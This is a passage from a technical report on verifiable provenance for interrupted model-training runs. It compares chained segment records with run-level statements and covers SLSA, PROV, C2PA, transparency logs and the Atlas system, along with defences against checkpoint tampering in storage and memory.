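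A platform could instead define its own build type for training segments and take the previous record's digest as an external parameter. Verifiers are supposed to reject external parameters they do not expect, so a general-purpose tool would no longer accept the segment by default. External parameters are also set at launch, so they cannot record the last executed step or why the segment ended. A new predicate type for training could include all of this information. In-toto invites proposals for uses that its existing types do not cover, and SLSA recommends its own provenance format but does not require it.

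### Walking back from the released weights

With complete records, a verifier can reconstruct the ancestry of the released model in five steps:

1. Compute the digest of the released weights and find the record that lists it as an output. This is the export, and its input is the step 10,000 checkpoint.
2. Follow the export's link to the previous record, which belongs to segment C. Confirm that C lists the step 10,000 checkpoint among its outputs. C's input is 5,000*.
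3. Follow C's link to the conversion, which made 5,000* from the step 5,000 checkpoint.
4. Follow the conversion's link to segment B, which lists the step 5,000 checkpoint as its second output. Count only steps 3,001 to 5,000 from this segment.
5. Follow B's link to segment A, which produced the step 3,000 checkpoint from the initial state at step 0.

During the walk, the verifier also checks each signature and applies its own rules for rejecting records. The step ranges should join without a gap or an overlap, as they do here, with 3,000 steps from A, 2,000 from B and 5,000 from C. The steps in the lineage used 10,000 different batches and skipped batches 5,901 to 6,000. The walk never visits checkpoint 6,000 (B), although B's record lists it.

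The verifier needs to start from the released weights. The export has a different digest from the step 10,000 checkpoint, so starting from that checkpoint would prove nothing about the file that users download. At the other end of the walk, segment A's record should give the code and random seed that created the initial weights, so that someone can recreate them. Otherwise "step 0" could be a model that had already been trained.

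The walk takes little time. Even for Llama 3, it would cover at most 467 segment records, plus any conversions. The released weights are the only large file the verifier has to hash. Checking the intermediate checkpoints too would take much longer, and the developer would need to have kept them.

### PROV and C2PA

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, has a more general vocabulary for graphs like this. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the origin of anything, from a web page to a car, in terms of entities, activities and the agents responsible for them. Checkpoints are entities and segments are activities. In PROV's notation, the main facts about segment C are:

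```
used(C, ckpt_5000_32gpu)
wasGeneratedBy(ckpt_10000, C)
wasDerivedFrom(ckpt_10000, ckpt_5000_32gpu)
```

The third line does not follow from the first two. *PROV-DM* gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a training job can open a checkpoint and then start from random weights. Listing a checkpoint only as an input is therefore a weaker claim than naming it as the parent.

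PROV also does not let software assume that if C derives from B and B derives from A, then C derives from A. Groth (2013), in *Re: prov-o rec confusion*, told a user that the working group could not agree on this rule because it does not obviously hold in some cases. He invited users who need it to define their own version of the relation. A format for training records would have to define one, because otherwise a program reading the graph could not conclude that the released weights derive from the step 3,000 checkpoint.

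PROV is good at recording why things happened. It can link an activity to the trigger that ended it, so segment A can point to a crash report. It can also link an activity to a responsible person and the plan that person followed. A plan is an entity with its own history, so PROV can represent amendments to a declared training plan, including the decision to skip 100 batches. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that some medical AI systems already store human approvals in the same graph as datasets and training jobs, and that auditors can search this graph.

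PROV does not protect against false records, and it does not require digests or signatures. A companion W3C document on accessing provenance warns that attackers may target the records and leaves their protection to other measures, such as signature checks. W3C also defines rules for validating a PROV graph, but these test whether its statements are consistent, so an invented history without contradictions would pass.

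The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for attaching a signed history to photos and videos, which lists the "ingredients" that went into each file. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends this to models. It recommends treating each checkpoint as a separate asset, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients. In the example run, checkpoint 7,000 would have 6,000 (C) as an ingredient, and 6,000 (C) would have 5,000*.

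This links files that never influenced each other. Segment B saved the step 4,000 checkpoint and continued training from memory, so the step 5,000 checkpoint does not depend on that file. If the step 4,000 file is later damaged, a strict C2PA verifier might reject a good model. PROV avoids this problem because an entity can only derive from something that an activity used, so the step 5,000 checkpoint would derive from the step 3,000 one, which segment B used.

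C2PA's guidance also does not specify how to label the link between two checkpoints. A C2PA software library, documented in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*, lets developers label an ingredient as a parent, a component or an input to a computation. "Parent" seems right for the earlier checkpoint and "input" for the dataset, but an example in C2PA's guidance labels a training dataset as a component, so two developers could easily label the same relationship differently.

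Jobs that save no checkpoint are a problem for both C2PA and SLSA. If segment C had crashed at step 5,500, a C2PA history would have had no new checkpoint to describe. SLSA provenance is an in-toto statement, which needs a subject, although the platform could use the job's log file as the subject. PROV can record an activity that generated nothing.

### Forks, averages and deleted checkpoints

If segment D also continues from the step 5,000 checkpoint, the graph shows a fork, with two paths leaving that node. But the records only link backwards, so C's record looks the same whether or not D exists. To find D, a verifier has to search every available record for other uses of the step 5,000 checkpoint or its converted copies. Spoczynski and colleagues keep records in an append-only log, which gives the verifier one place to search. W3C describes a way for people who use a resource to notify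 its publisher, so that links can also point forwards. Neither method reveals D if the developer never submits its record.

Averaging gives one checkpoint several parents. Suppose the team releases the average of the checkpoints from steps 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000. A verifier should count 10,000 steps in its lineage, because the three checkpoints share most of their history and adding their step numbers, which gives 27,000, counts the shared steps more than once. If the team instead averages the final checkpoints of C and D, the result has 15,000 lineage steps (5,000 shared and 5,000 from each branch) but no meaningful step number of its own.

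A merge record must include each checkpoint's coefficient in the average, because a checkpoint with a coefficient of zero contributed nothing. It must also include the order of the additions. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can produce a different digest, and SLSA's list of dependencies is unordered. Teams often average only the model weights, so a segment that continues from the result must get its optimizer values from another source, and its record must list that source as another input. C2PA's guidance does not mention averaging, and it explicitly leaves open how to represent ensembles, in which several models run together to produce one output.

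Deleted checkpoints will probably be the most common difficulty, because checkpoints take up so much storage. The example run writes 13, including the initial state and the converted copy. If each were as large as Beam's 7.7 TB checkpoints, they would take up 100 TB. Deleting a checkpoint leaves its digest in the records, so a verifier can still follow the graph through that point. But nobody can hash the file again, compare it with a converted copy or train from it, so the verifier has to trust whoever signed the record. Keeping only the five checkpoints that were read from storage or exported in the final model's history (0, 3,000, 5,000, 5,000* and 10,000) would preserve the start and end of every lineage activity and use less than half the storage.

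PROV can record when an entity was deleted and which activity deleted it. Every use of an entity must come before its deletion, so a validity check would catch a record of a conversion reading the step 5,000 checkpoint a day after it was deleted. SLSA provenance only describes how an artifact was produced, so a deletion needs a separate attestation. C2PA's guidance accepts provenance for the final model alone if intermediate checkpoints "do not exist or will not be used for releasing a version". That is sensible for tracking published versions but too lenient for an audit, because a developer could meet the condition by deleting the checkpoints.

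### Experiment trackers

Many teams already have most of this graph in an experiment tracker, a program that logs the settings, measurements and files of each training job. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents yProv4ML, a tracker that writes its logs in a PROV format. It stores checkpoints and source code as artifacts, fixed settings as parameters, and changing values such as loss and power use as metrics. One experiment can contain several "run executions", so segments A, B and C would probably appear as three executions.

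According to Padovani and colleagues, most machine learning frameworks store provenance in proprietary formats, which makes it hard to combine records from different tools. Some of these formats can be converted. For example, MLflow2PROV combines logs from the tracker MLflow with the history of the source code into a PROV graph.

The bigger problem for a verifier is that, according to Spoczynski and colleagues, trackers such as Weights & Biases, Neptune and Kubeflow Pipelines typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. A reader therefore has no cryptographic way to tell whether the training job wrote an entry or someone changed it later. Signing an export of the log after training would not rule out changes made before the signing. Atlas instead collects metadata from Kubeflow during the job and signs it with a key generated inside a trusted execution environment.

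A signed segment record can also make later changes to a tracker's log detectable. SLSA's byproducts section is meant for files such as logs, so segment B's record could include the digest of its tracker log there. The log contains the loss curve that led the team to abandon the branch. If someone later edits the curve to hide the spike, the log will no longer match the digest.

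## Chained segment records compared with one statement for the whole run

To trace a released model back to step 0, a verifier needs a signed record for every segment in its ancestry, including segments that ended in a crash. A developer could instead sign one statement about the whole run after training ends. This takes less work and gives the verifier a single document to check, but it protects much less of what happens between segments.

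### What each scheme claims

In a chain of segment records, the platform makes a small claim after each segment. For segment C, it claims that it ran a job with certain code and settings, starting from checkpoint 5,000*, and that the job produced five later checkpoints. In this record, the platform doesn't claim how 5,000* was made and only points to the conversion's record. Nobody signs a claim about the whole run, so the verifier has to infer it by joining the records.

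In a run-level statement, the signer claims that the released weights came from a particular run with a particular dataset, code and settings. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that works this way. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training parameters. After training, the platform produces a signed bill of materials listing what went into the model, and an in-toto file with the digests of the inputs and outputs. If the job is never interrupted, a run-level statement is about as informative as a segment record, because the run has only one segment.

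| | Chain of segment records | Run-level statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each job turned a stated checkpoint into later ones | The released weights came from the described run |
| Signer | The platform's control plane | The platform or the developer |
| Time of signing | After each segment | After the whole run |
| Trusted between segments | Whatever computes the digests when jobs load and save checkpoints | Checkpoint storage, the scheduler, the administrators and whoever compiled the history |

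The most important difference is when the signing happens. In the example run, the platform can sign segment A's record after 8.9 hours, while a run-level statement has to wait for all 45 hours of training. During Beam's pretraining, a platform could have signed a record about every five hours, instead of one statement after 21.9 days. Someone who signs at the end has to rely on what other people and programs recorded during the run. The statement can list a digest for every intermediate checkpoint, but if nobody computed those digests when the jobs saved the files, the list only describes the files as they are on the last day.

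Both schemes assume that the machines performed the computation the record describes. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) notes that existing attestations of models and datasets make the same assumption. It proposes a monitor that produces evidence about the execution itself, but the monitor cannot observe what a GPU writes to its own memory, where most of the work of training a large model takes place.

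### Checking a chain

Before the first check, the verifier lists the platforms it trusts, along with their keys and the highest SLSA level it will credit each one with. It then works backwards:

1. Compute the digest of the released weights and find the record that lists it as an output.
2. Check the record's signature and confirm that the key belongs to a trusted platform.
3. Compare the build type and the external parameters with the declared plan. Reject the record if it contains a parameter the plan does not explain.
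4. Read the digest of the input checkpoint. Reject the record if there is none, unless it belongs to the first segment.
5. Fetch the previous record by its digest. Confirm that it belongs to the same run and lists the input checkpoint as an output.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 back to the first segment, and recreate the initial weights.
7. Confirm that the ranges of steps and data join up and match the plan.

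### Checking a run-level statement

This procedure is much shorter:

1. Compute the digest of the released weights and compare it with the one in the statement.
2. Check the signature and confirm that the verifier trusts the signer.
3. Compare the code, dataset and settings in the statement with the declared plan.
4. Hash any other files the developer provides, such as the dataset or the metrics, and compare their digests with the statement.

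*AIBoMGen* offers the signature and file checks through an online interface. None of the four steps tests what happened between segments. The shorter procedure also saves the verifier very little. Llama 3's pretraining would need one signature check instead of several hundred, but a computer can do several hundred in about a second. The developer gains more, because nobody has to change the software that launches and restarts jobs.

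### Why the input checkpoint has to be mandatory

A verifier who followed only SLSA's recommendations could skip steps 4 to 6 of the chain procedure. SLSA recommends checking the signature, the output digest and the parameters, but treats checking a build's dependencies as optional. This makes sense for ordinary software, but a chain of checkpoints needs the dependency check to link each segment to the one before it.

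A platform can follow every SLSA rule and still leave out which checkpoint a segment trained from. When a parameter refers to a file, SLSA advises platforms to put the file's digest in the list of dependencies rather than among the parameters. The external parameters must be complete, but the list of dependencies is only a best effort, even at Level 3. If an operator launches segment C with the path of a checkpoint folder, the path goes into the external parameters, while the checkpoint's digest goes into the list of dependencies, which may omit it.

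Another difficulty is that the job itself may report the digests of its outputs. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* accepts this because a verifier rejects builds from the wrong repository. But an insider at an AI company could run an approved job from the right repository and place weights they trained elsewhere in the job's checkpoint folder. If the platform signs whatever digests the job reports from that folder, those weights get a genuine record. SLSA asks platforms to document which fields a job can fill in without verification, but it exempts output digests, so a verifier may not learn of this risk from the documentation.

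Finally, an artifact's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies. SLSA separates them because, if every dependency needed the same level, developers would have to start at the beginning of the supply chain, and one unfinished component would block everyone downstream. This makes sense for an app and its compiler, but it is a poor reason to ignore the link between two segments of one run, because the same developer usually controls both, and the input checkpoint contains nearly all of the training so far.

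A chain therefore needs a policy of its own, with at least these requirements:

- The launch command for each segment must include the digest of its input checkpoint, which makes the digest an external parameter.
- The control plane must compute the digests of inputs and outputs itself.
- Every input checkpoint must be an output in an accepted record from the same run.
- If a record has no input checkpoint, the verifier must reject it unless it belongs to the first segment.

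The input digest is different for every segment, and SLSA warns that parameters are hard to verify if they change with every build. Here, though, the verifier can take the expected value from the previous record. The scheduler has to supply the digest automatically when it restarts a job, because a large run may restart several times a day and copying digests by hand would be tedious.

### Atlas

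Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, shows how a chain can work in practice. It is meant for developers who rent machines from a cloud provider and exchange files through a model hub. The design assumes that the log operator, the verifiers and the model's users are trustworthy, but makes no such assumption about the developer, the provider or the hub. It does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

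A program called the attestation client runs alongside the training job. It hashes every file that enters or leaves the job, and records the settings and the changes to the weights. When an operation ends, the client signs a record with a key generated in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can prove to others which software it is running. The client then sends this record, which links to the records of verified inputs, to a log that the Intel team built by extending Sigstore's Rekor.

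When a job takes in a file, the client asks a verification service to check it in three stages. The service first checks the signatures and compares the file's digest with a known good value in the log. It then checks the hardware's evidence that the expected software ran. Lastly, it follows the chain backwards as far as the verifier's policy specifies. If the policy only went back one record, the service could accept segment C based on the conversion's record without checking segments A and B. Atlas only links to inputs that passed verification, so the policy also has to treat a missing link as a failure. Otherwise, a segment with an unverified checkpoint could look like the start of a new run.

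Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the log also exposes dependencies that a developer fails to declare. The argument is convincing for files that pass through a job the client monitors, but the client cannot record training on a machine where it isn't installed. The prototype is also weaker than the design because, to simplify the implementation, the team put the verification service in the same container as the client, on the infrastructure of the provider that the service is supposed to check.

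The team tested Atlas on two fine-tuning projects. One adapted BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and followed it through to deployment. The other adapted BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. The slowdown of less than 8% came mostly from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing reduced it by up to half. The team does not report testing a job that stopped and resumed.

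Atlas cannot currently handle large training runs. Spoczynski and colleagues list distributed training as future work because it would require many TEEs to attest one another and a way to verify the communication between them. They also describe limited support for attesting GPUs as an obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) later connected a faster, GPU-based method for verifying model files to Atlas's command-line tool. This could help with multi-terabyte checkpoints, but it does not solve the problem of coordinating attestation across TEEs.

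### Checking before the next segment starts

A verifier who finds a bad link after the run has ended can reject the model, but the developer has already paid for the training. It would be better to check each checkpoint before the next segment loads it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an "attestation-aware promotion gate" that could do this. Every model, dataset or software package must pass it before entering a training or deployment environment. The gate checks the file format, verifies signatures and provenance if they exist, and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and writes an audit record of the decision.

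The gate would need changes before it could protect a resumed run. Tan and colleagues want it to verify training claims about the data, code, software environment, hyperparameters, hardware, logs and output digests. These claims do not include the checkpoint that training started from, so the operator would have to add it.

The operator would also have to decide what to do when a checkpoint has no record. Tan and colleagues quarantine files with insufficient evidence because many third-party files have no signed provenance. A developer's own checkpoints should all have records, although a crash might stop the platform from writing one. If the operator quarantines a checkpoint in the middle of a run, a cluster the size of Beam's loses 6,144 GPU-hours for every hour spent investigating. Going back to the last checkpoint with a valid record will often waste less compute. In the example run,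 returning to step 4,000 instead of step 5,000 would mean repeating 1,000 steps, which takes 2.8 hours on 64 GPUs.

Nobody has tested the gate yet. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper, and its evaluation plan measures coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate could score well on this measure and still let some attacks through. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's experiments with reused test results suggest that a checkpoint gate would miss many attacks if it accepted any validly signed checkpoint.

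### Seven attacks on the example run

The table below compares the two schemes, assuming that the chain's verifier applies the policy described above and that, except in the last two rows, the platform signs honestly.

| Attack | Example | Chain of segment records | Run-level statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped checkpoint | Someone alters the step 5,000 file before the conversion | Detected, because the digest no longer matches B's output | Missed, unless the platform checked the file at the time |
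| Omitted segment | The developer withholds B's record | Detected, because no record explains the step 5,000 checkpoint | Missed |
| Spliced foreign run | C starts from another project's checkpoint | Detected, but only because the policy requires the same run | Missed |
| Hidden fork | D also continues from step 5,000 | Missed | Missed |
| Early cut-off | The developer presents step 8,000 as the end of the run | Detected only by comparing the step count with the plan | Detected if the signer only signs for completed runs |
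| Backdated record | Someone writes A's record weeks later with an old date | The order of the records is fixed, but the dates are not | Missed |
| Stolen key | A thief signs a false history | The thief has to replace every later record too | One forged signature is enough |

The chain does better on most rows, but it catches a spliced foreign run only if the policy checks the run identifier or the declared plan. Suppose another team at the same company has trained a model on private customer data and has a complete set of genuine records. If segment C starts from that team's step 5,000 checkpoint, every signature is valid and every digest matches, even though the first half of the training belongs to a different project.

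The links between ancestors expose an omitted segment only if the final model descends from it. The second link, which points to the run's most recent record of any kind, also exposes omitted segments that were abandoned. It does not expose segment D if D never had a record.

A run-level statement guards against early cut-off better than chained records do. If someone removes the last few records from a valid chain, the remaining records still form a valid chain. A verifier can't tell from the record of a segment that ends at step 8,000 whether more training followed. When the signer issues a statement only once, at the end of the run, the verifier knows from it that the run is over.

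Chaining adds little protection against a stolen key if every record is signed with the same key. In the example run, a thief who changes segment A's record must also re-sign the records for B, the conversion, C and the export, but this takes a fraction of a second. Anyone who already has copies of the original records can detect the change. Changing the key after each record and deleting the old one also helps, because a thief who steals the current key cannot re-sign earlier records. How a platform can keep its keys safe when machines restart is a separate problem.

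### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log stores those copies permanently. It is an append-only list that outsiders can search, and it normally arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and so on until one digest, called the root, represents the entire log. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that a record is in the log, the operator needs to provide only one digest per level of the tree, or about 10 for a log with 1,000 entries and about 20 for one with a million.

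SLSA recommends that developers publish the digest of each attestation in a third-party log. It also recommends logs for detecting and recovering from stolen keys. The key's owner can spot any false record that a thief signs and logs, and a verifier who accepts only logged records will reject any that the thief doesn't log. Logging digests instead of full records keeps the training details private, although the number and timing of the entries could still reveal how often a run broke down.

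A log also gives each record a latest possible date, because a record must exist before anyone can log its digest. It does not give an earliest date, but the platform can add one by including the log's current root in the record when a segment starts. Nobody could have known that root in advance, so the record must be newer than the root and older than its own log entry. For segment C, the root and the log entry should be at least 27.8 hours apart. If they are only an hour apart, 5,000 steps cannot have run on 32 GPUs in between.

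These benefits depend on the operator not rewriting the log. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies a log to the tools that language models use, and its guarantee holds only if people preserve the roots and export them outside the system. A developer who has the only copies of the roots can rebuild the entire log with different entries. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) therefore publishes the root of its training logs on a blockchain, where the developer cannot replace it without leaving a trace. Neither method helps if the developer wrote a false entry or left one out.

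### Logging segments and closing the run

A combined design can use both schemes. The platform logs records while the run is in progress, and the developer signs a closing statement that commits to the complete set:

1. Before training, the developer logs the plan and a run identifier.
2. Before each segment starts, the control plane logs a start entry with the run identifier, the digest of the input checkpoint, the digest of the previous record and the current root of the log.
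3. When the job saves a checkpoint, the control plane logs its digest.
4. When the segment ends, the control plane logs the segment record. If the segment crashed, the control plane writes the record from the digests it has already logged.
5. At the end of the run, the developer signs and logs a closing statement with the digest of the released weights, the number of segment records and conversion records, and a Merkle root computed from all of them, including records of abandoned work.

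The verifier starts with the closing statement and collects every log entry with the same run identifier. It checks that the number of records and the Merkle root match, that every start entry has a corresponding record, and that no entries follow the closing statement. It then checks the chain as before. For the example run, the log would have 25 entries: one plan, five start entries, 13 checkpoint digests, five records and one closing statement. This counts the conversion and the export as activities with their own start entries, and the initial state as a checkpoint. The released weights already appear in the export's record.

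Parts of this design already exist. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists have their training verified by colleagues. A scientist first posts a blueprint to a ledger, giving the dataset, architecture, hyperparameters and procedure. During training, the scientist logs one Merkle root per epoch (one pass through the data), covering all of that epoch's checkpoints. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, so a scientist whose run fails cannot quietly remove it. However, scientists can experiment freely before posting a blueprint, and the ledger does not record those experiments. Nguyen and colleagues allow this deliberately, because researchers rarely know the right settings in advance. They tested the system on networks with at most 500,000 parameters.

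SLSA's verification summary could serve as a model for the closing statement. Someone who has examined an artifact and its attestations signs the result, so that others do not have to repeat the work. A developer could let an auditor examine confidential segment records and publish only the summary. But readers could easily misunderstand the level in the summary, which according to SLSA applies to the artifact and not to its dependencies. For the example run, "Level 3" would describe only the export that produced the released weights, not the 10,000 steps of training before it.

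The summary can include a separate count of the dependencies at each level. If this field is missing, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, and if it is present but empty, the artifact has none. For the example run, the count would include four checkpoints (10,000, 5,000*, 5,000 and 3,000), the dataset and the software. But a count of four checkpoints at Level 3 doesn't show that they form a chain, and one of them could come from another project. The summary also has an optional list of the attestations the verifier used, and a verifier who fills it in has to list all of them. A closing statement for a training run should make this list mandatory and include the abandoned records.

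The combined design exposes an early cut-off, because a run without a closing statement is visibly unfinished. It also limits backdating, and a thief would need both the platform's key and the developer's key to forge a complete run. The design reveals segment D if the platform launched D and logged its start, but the fork remains hidden if D ran on another cluster that logs nothing.

Platforms can also record training in much smaller pieces. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) creates a record for every weight update. Each record contains short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and the state after one update has to match the state before the next. The same rule applies to a restart, which is treated as another boundary between updates. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, this increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by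 up to 11%. At the same rate, Beam's pretraining would have taken about four days longer, although nobody has shown that the overhead stays the same for a model that large.

### When the developer controls the signer

All of this works well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but much less well against a developer who owns the cluster, runs the control plane and holds the keys, because every signature then comes from the party the verifier suspects. SLSA does not cover dishonest developers or malicious insiders who run the build platform.

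A log makes lying harder because the developer has to decide what to record before it knows how the training will turn out. Suppose it logs segment C but secretly trains segment D, and D produces the better model. D has no records from the time it ran, so the developer cannot present it as the result of the logged run. To be able to present either one, the developer would have to log both, which would reveal the fork.

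A patient developer can get around this by training first and logging later. It trains C and D in secret and picks the better one. Then it logs a start entry, waits 27.8 hours while releasing the digests of the finished checkpoints one at a time, and signs a segment record at the end. Every date is plausible and every digest matches a real file. The deception takes some time and the computing power for the secret training, but the developer does not have to break any cryptography.

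The signer therefore has to be something the developer does not control. A cloud provider could sign the records, if the verifier trusts it not to collude with a large customer. Atlas uses keys from TEEs, so the verifier must trust the processor's manufacturer instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI chips could occasionally save snapshots of their memory, ideally signed by the chips themselves. It rates the feasibility as medium, with a timescale of one to five years. Liu and Sharma instead give the developer an obfuscated program that creates the signatures on the developer's own machines. They state that they assume the developer cannot extract the program's code or imitate it, but a developer with a valuable model to protect would have a strong incentive to try.

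An independent signer can attest only the hardware it runs on. If the developer trains on other machines and brings the result back as an ordinary file, the signer has no record of that work, so the verifier has to look for signs of it in the weights or repeat part of the training.

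## Tampering with checkpoints in storage and in other machines' memory

In a chain of segment records, the output digest in each record has to match the input digest in the next. But a digest only describes the bytes a program read at one moment, and a checkpoint passes through several kinds of memory and storage between segments. Comparing digests therefore can't detect a change made before the first hash, because the altered version gets a valid record, or a change made after the last check, because the bytes aren't compared again.

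### From the accelerator to storage and back

Suppose segment B of the example run saves its step 5,000 checkpoint from 64 GPUs in eight host machines. A host is the ordinary computer, with its own processor and memory, that the GPUs plug into. Saving and reloading then work roughly like this:

1. At the end of step 5,000, each GPU holds its part of the weights and optimizer values.
2. Each host copies these values into its own memory. Training waits a few seconds for the copy and then continues with step 5,001.
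3. A background process on each host turns the copy into a file and uploads it to object storage, a service that keeps files under names. This can take minutes.
4. After all eight files have arrived, one process writes an index of their contents and updates a small pointer file that names the latest checkpoint.
5. At a restart, each host reads the pointer, the index and its files into memory, rebuilds the values and copies them to its GPUs.

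Different people can interfere at each stage, and a late first digest misses everything that happened before it.

| Location | Who can alter the checkpoint there | What a first digest at this point misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The training code and whoever controls the host | No changes made during saving |
| Host memory | Anyone with administrator rights on the host | Changes during the copy from the GPU |
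| Object storage | Anyone with a password that allows writing, and the storage administrators | Changes on the host and during the upload |
| Host memory at reload | Anyone with administrator rights on the new host | Every change since the save |

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, the Intel Labs paper that extends Atlas, makes similarly pessimistic assumptions. It treats the host's operating system, the network and the storage as untrusted, along with any connection between processor and GPU that lacks hardware protection. It also warns of malicious devices that write to GPU memory without going through the processor.

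### Between copying and hashing

If the background process hashes the finished file, two minutes might pass between the copy and the digest. During that time, an administrator can change the copy in host memory. By then, training has advanced 12 steps, so the GPUs no longer hold the original values for comparison.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. For a checkpoint, the earliest opportunity is while the values are still on the GPU or have just reached host memory. The training job is best placed to hash them there, but it can report false digests, so a chain needs the control plane to compute them. The control plane normally has access only to the uploaded file, so it computes its digest later than the job could.

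A platform can have the job report a digest when it copies the state, then have the control plane hash the uploaded file and compare the two. Any change in between, including accidental corruption, causes a mismatch. A match does not rule out a compromised job, but an attacker would have to control the job when it saves the state, instead of having several minutes to alter the copy. Both programs must hash the same bytes in the same way, so the job must put the values into their final file format before hashing them.

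### Files from different steps

When a checkpoint is split across eight files, someone can tamper with it by mixing files from different steps, which is impossible with a single file. Suppose someone replaces the third host's file with the version from step 4,000. Every file is still genuine, and if each has its own signature, every signature is valid. But together the files form a state that training never produced, because one eighth of it is 1,000 steps older than the rest. The tensors still have the right shapes, so the job can load them without an error. The loss might jump after the restart and then recover, which the team could easily mistake for an ordinary problem.

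Files from different checkpoints can also get mixed by accident. Object storage usually replaces files one at a time, so if a job crashes while overwriting its old checkpoint, the folder can contain files from both the old and new checkpoints. Using a new folder for every checkpoint prevents this accident, but an attacker can still mix the files deliberately.

CoSAI advises against signing a model's files separately, partly for this reason. It recommends a single signed manifest that lists every file with its digest. Hosts can still hash their own files in parallel, and for extremely large models they can hash portions of each file. A root digest computed from the list identifies the whole checkpoint.

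The manifest only helps if the program that compiles it can identify which files belong to the same checkpoint. If the program hashes whatever is in the folder an hour after the save, it may sign a mixture of files from different steps. Each host should therefore report the step number with its digest, and the program should not combine digests from different steps.

Hosts can also end up with a mixture of checkpoints when they reload. CoSAI notes that a manifest lets a verifier check only the files it needs, which suits a cluster where each host loads one part of the checkpoint. But an attacker could give seven hosts the manifest for step 5,000 and the eighth the manifest for step 4,000, and every host's check would succeed because both manifests have valid signatures. To prevent this, all the hosts have to agree on one root digest before any of them loads its files.

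### A redirected "latest" pointer

Many jobs use a pointer file to find their starting checkpoint. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, this is a text file called `latest` that contains the name of a folder. Anyone who can write to the storage can change that name without changing any checkpoint.

If the pointer points to step 4,000 instead of step 5,000, the job repeats 1,000 steps. If it points to checkpoint 6,000 (B), training continues on the abandoned branch. In both cases, all the files and signatures are genuine. Signing the pointer does not prevent this, because the attacker can restore an older signed pointer (a stale-state attack).

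Including the root digest in the launch command is safer, and the policy for chained records already requires it. The job then uses the pointer only to find the files, and a wrong pointer makes the check fail. For automatic restarts, the scheduler has to get the digest from the platform's own records, not from the storage folder.

Many storage services can also keep old versions of a file or lock it for a fixed period. This protects the genuine checkpoint from deletion but does not stop anyone from adding another checkpoint and redirecting the job to it.

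### Between checking and loading

A job can verify a checkpoint and still train from different bytes. Suppose a launch script runs a verification tool, which reads every file, and then starts the training program, which reads every file again. If an attacker swaps a file between the two reads, the check will not detect the swap. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack.

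Slow hashing gives the attacker more time to change a file after it passes its check. According to the Intel paper, hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, and a model close to 1 TB can take tens of minutes. In a job with many hosts, the first file to pass its check stays exposed until the slowest host has finished. According to the same paper, slow checks also encourage operators to store and reuse a successful result, even though the files may have changed since.

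CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it from disk into memory. This shortens the time in which someone could change the file between the check and the load, but does not eliminate it. A stricter program would read each file once, hash the copy in memory and load the values from that copy. Someone who can only write to storage could then no longer alter the values after they are hashed. An administrator on the host could still change the copy before it reaches the GPU, and detecting that change would require hashing on the GPU.

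The launch script also has to act on the verification result. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line scripts in the first stable version of its model-signing tool had a bug, which version 1.0.1 fixed. When verification failed, they reported both a failure and a pass, then exited with a success code. A launch script that relied on the exit code would have started training from an altered checkpoint.

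### Checkpoints that run code

Some checkpoint formats let an attacker run code as well as change the stored values. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call almost any function. An outsider who can only write to storage could add such a call to a checkpoint. The code would then run on every machine that loads the file, with the permissions of the training job. It could alter the weights after the check or report false digests for later checkpoints.

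Chaudhuri and colleagues advise against pickle and suggest SafeTensors, a format designed to store tensors without executable code. They note that PyTorch's .pth files can use pickle, and that TensorFlow's SavedModel format can run arbitrary code through Lambda layers. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule an organization could enforce when loading models.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has by default accepted only tensors and a limited set of other types. Programmers can turn this restriction off, and may want to for resumable checkpoints, which often contain settings and other objects besides tensors. PyTorch's format for distributed checkpoints has also stored its index as a pickle, in a file called `.metadata`. The manifest therefore has to cover the index, and the job has to check the index before opening it. Hashing the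 tensors on the GPU would be too late, because any malicious code would already have run.

### Signing tools

In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues advised signing every checkpoint of a long job on shared machines. Their advice fits this threat well, and they explicitly consider a trainer who does not trust the company's internal storage. Their library left checkpoint signing off by default, but they were exploring ways to speed it up by running it in parallel.

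Google later announced the library's first stable version, which it developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use, including when another training run starts from it. For an interrupted run, this means verifying the checkpoint at every restart. Google says the guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that frameworks sign a model automatically whenever a program saves it. Google still described integration with training frameworks as a plan.

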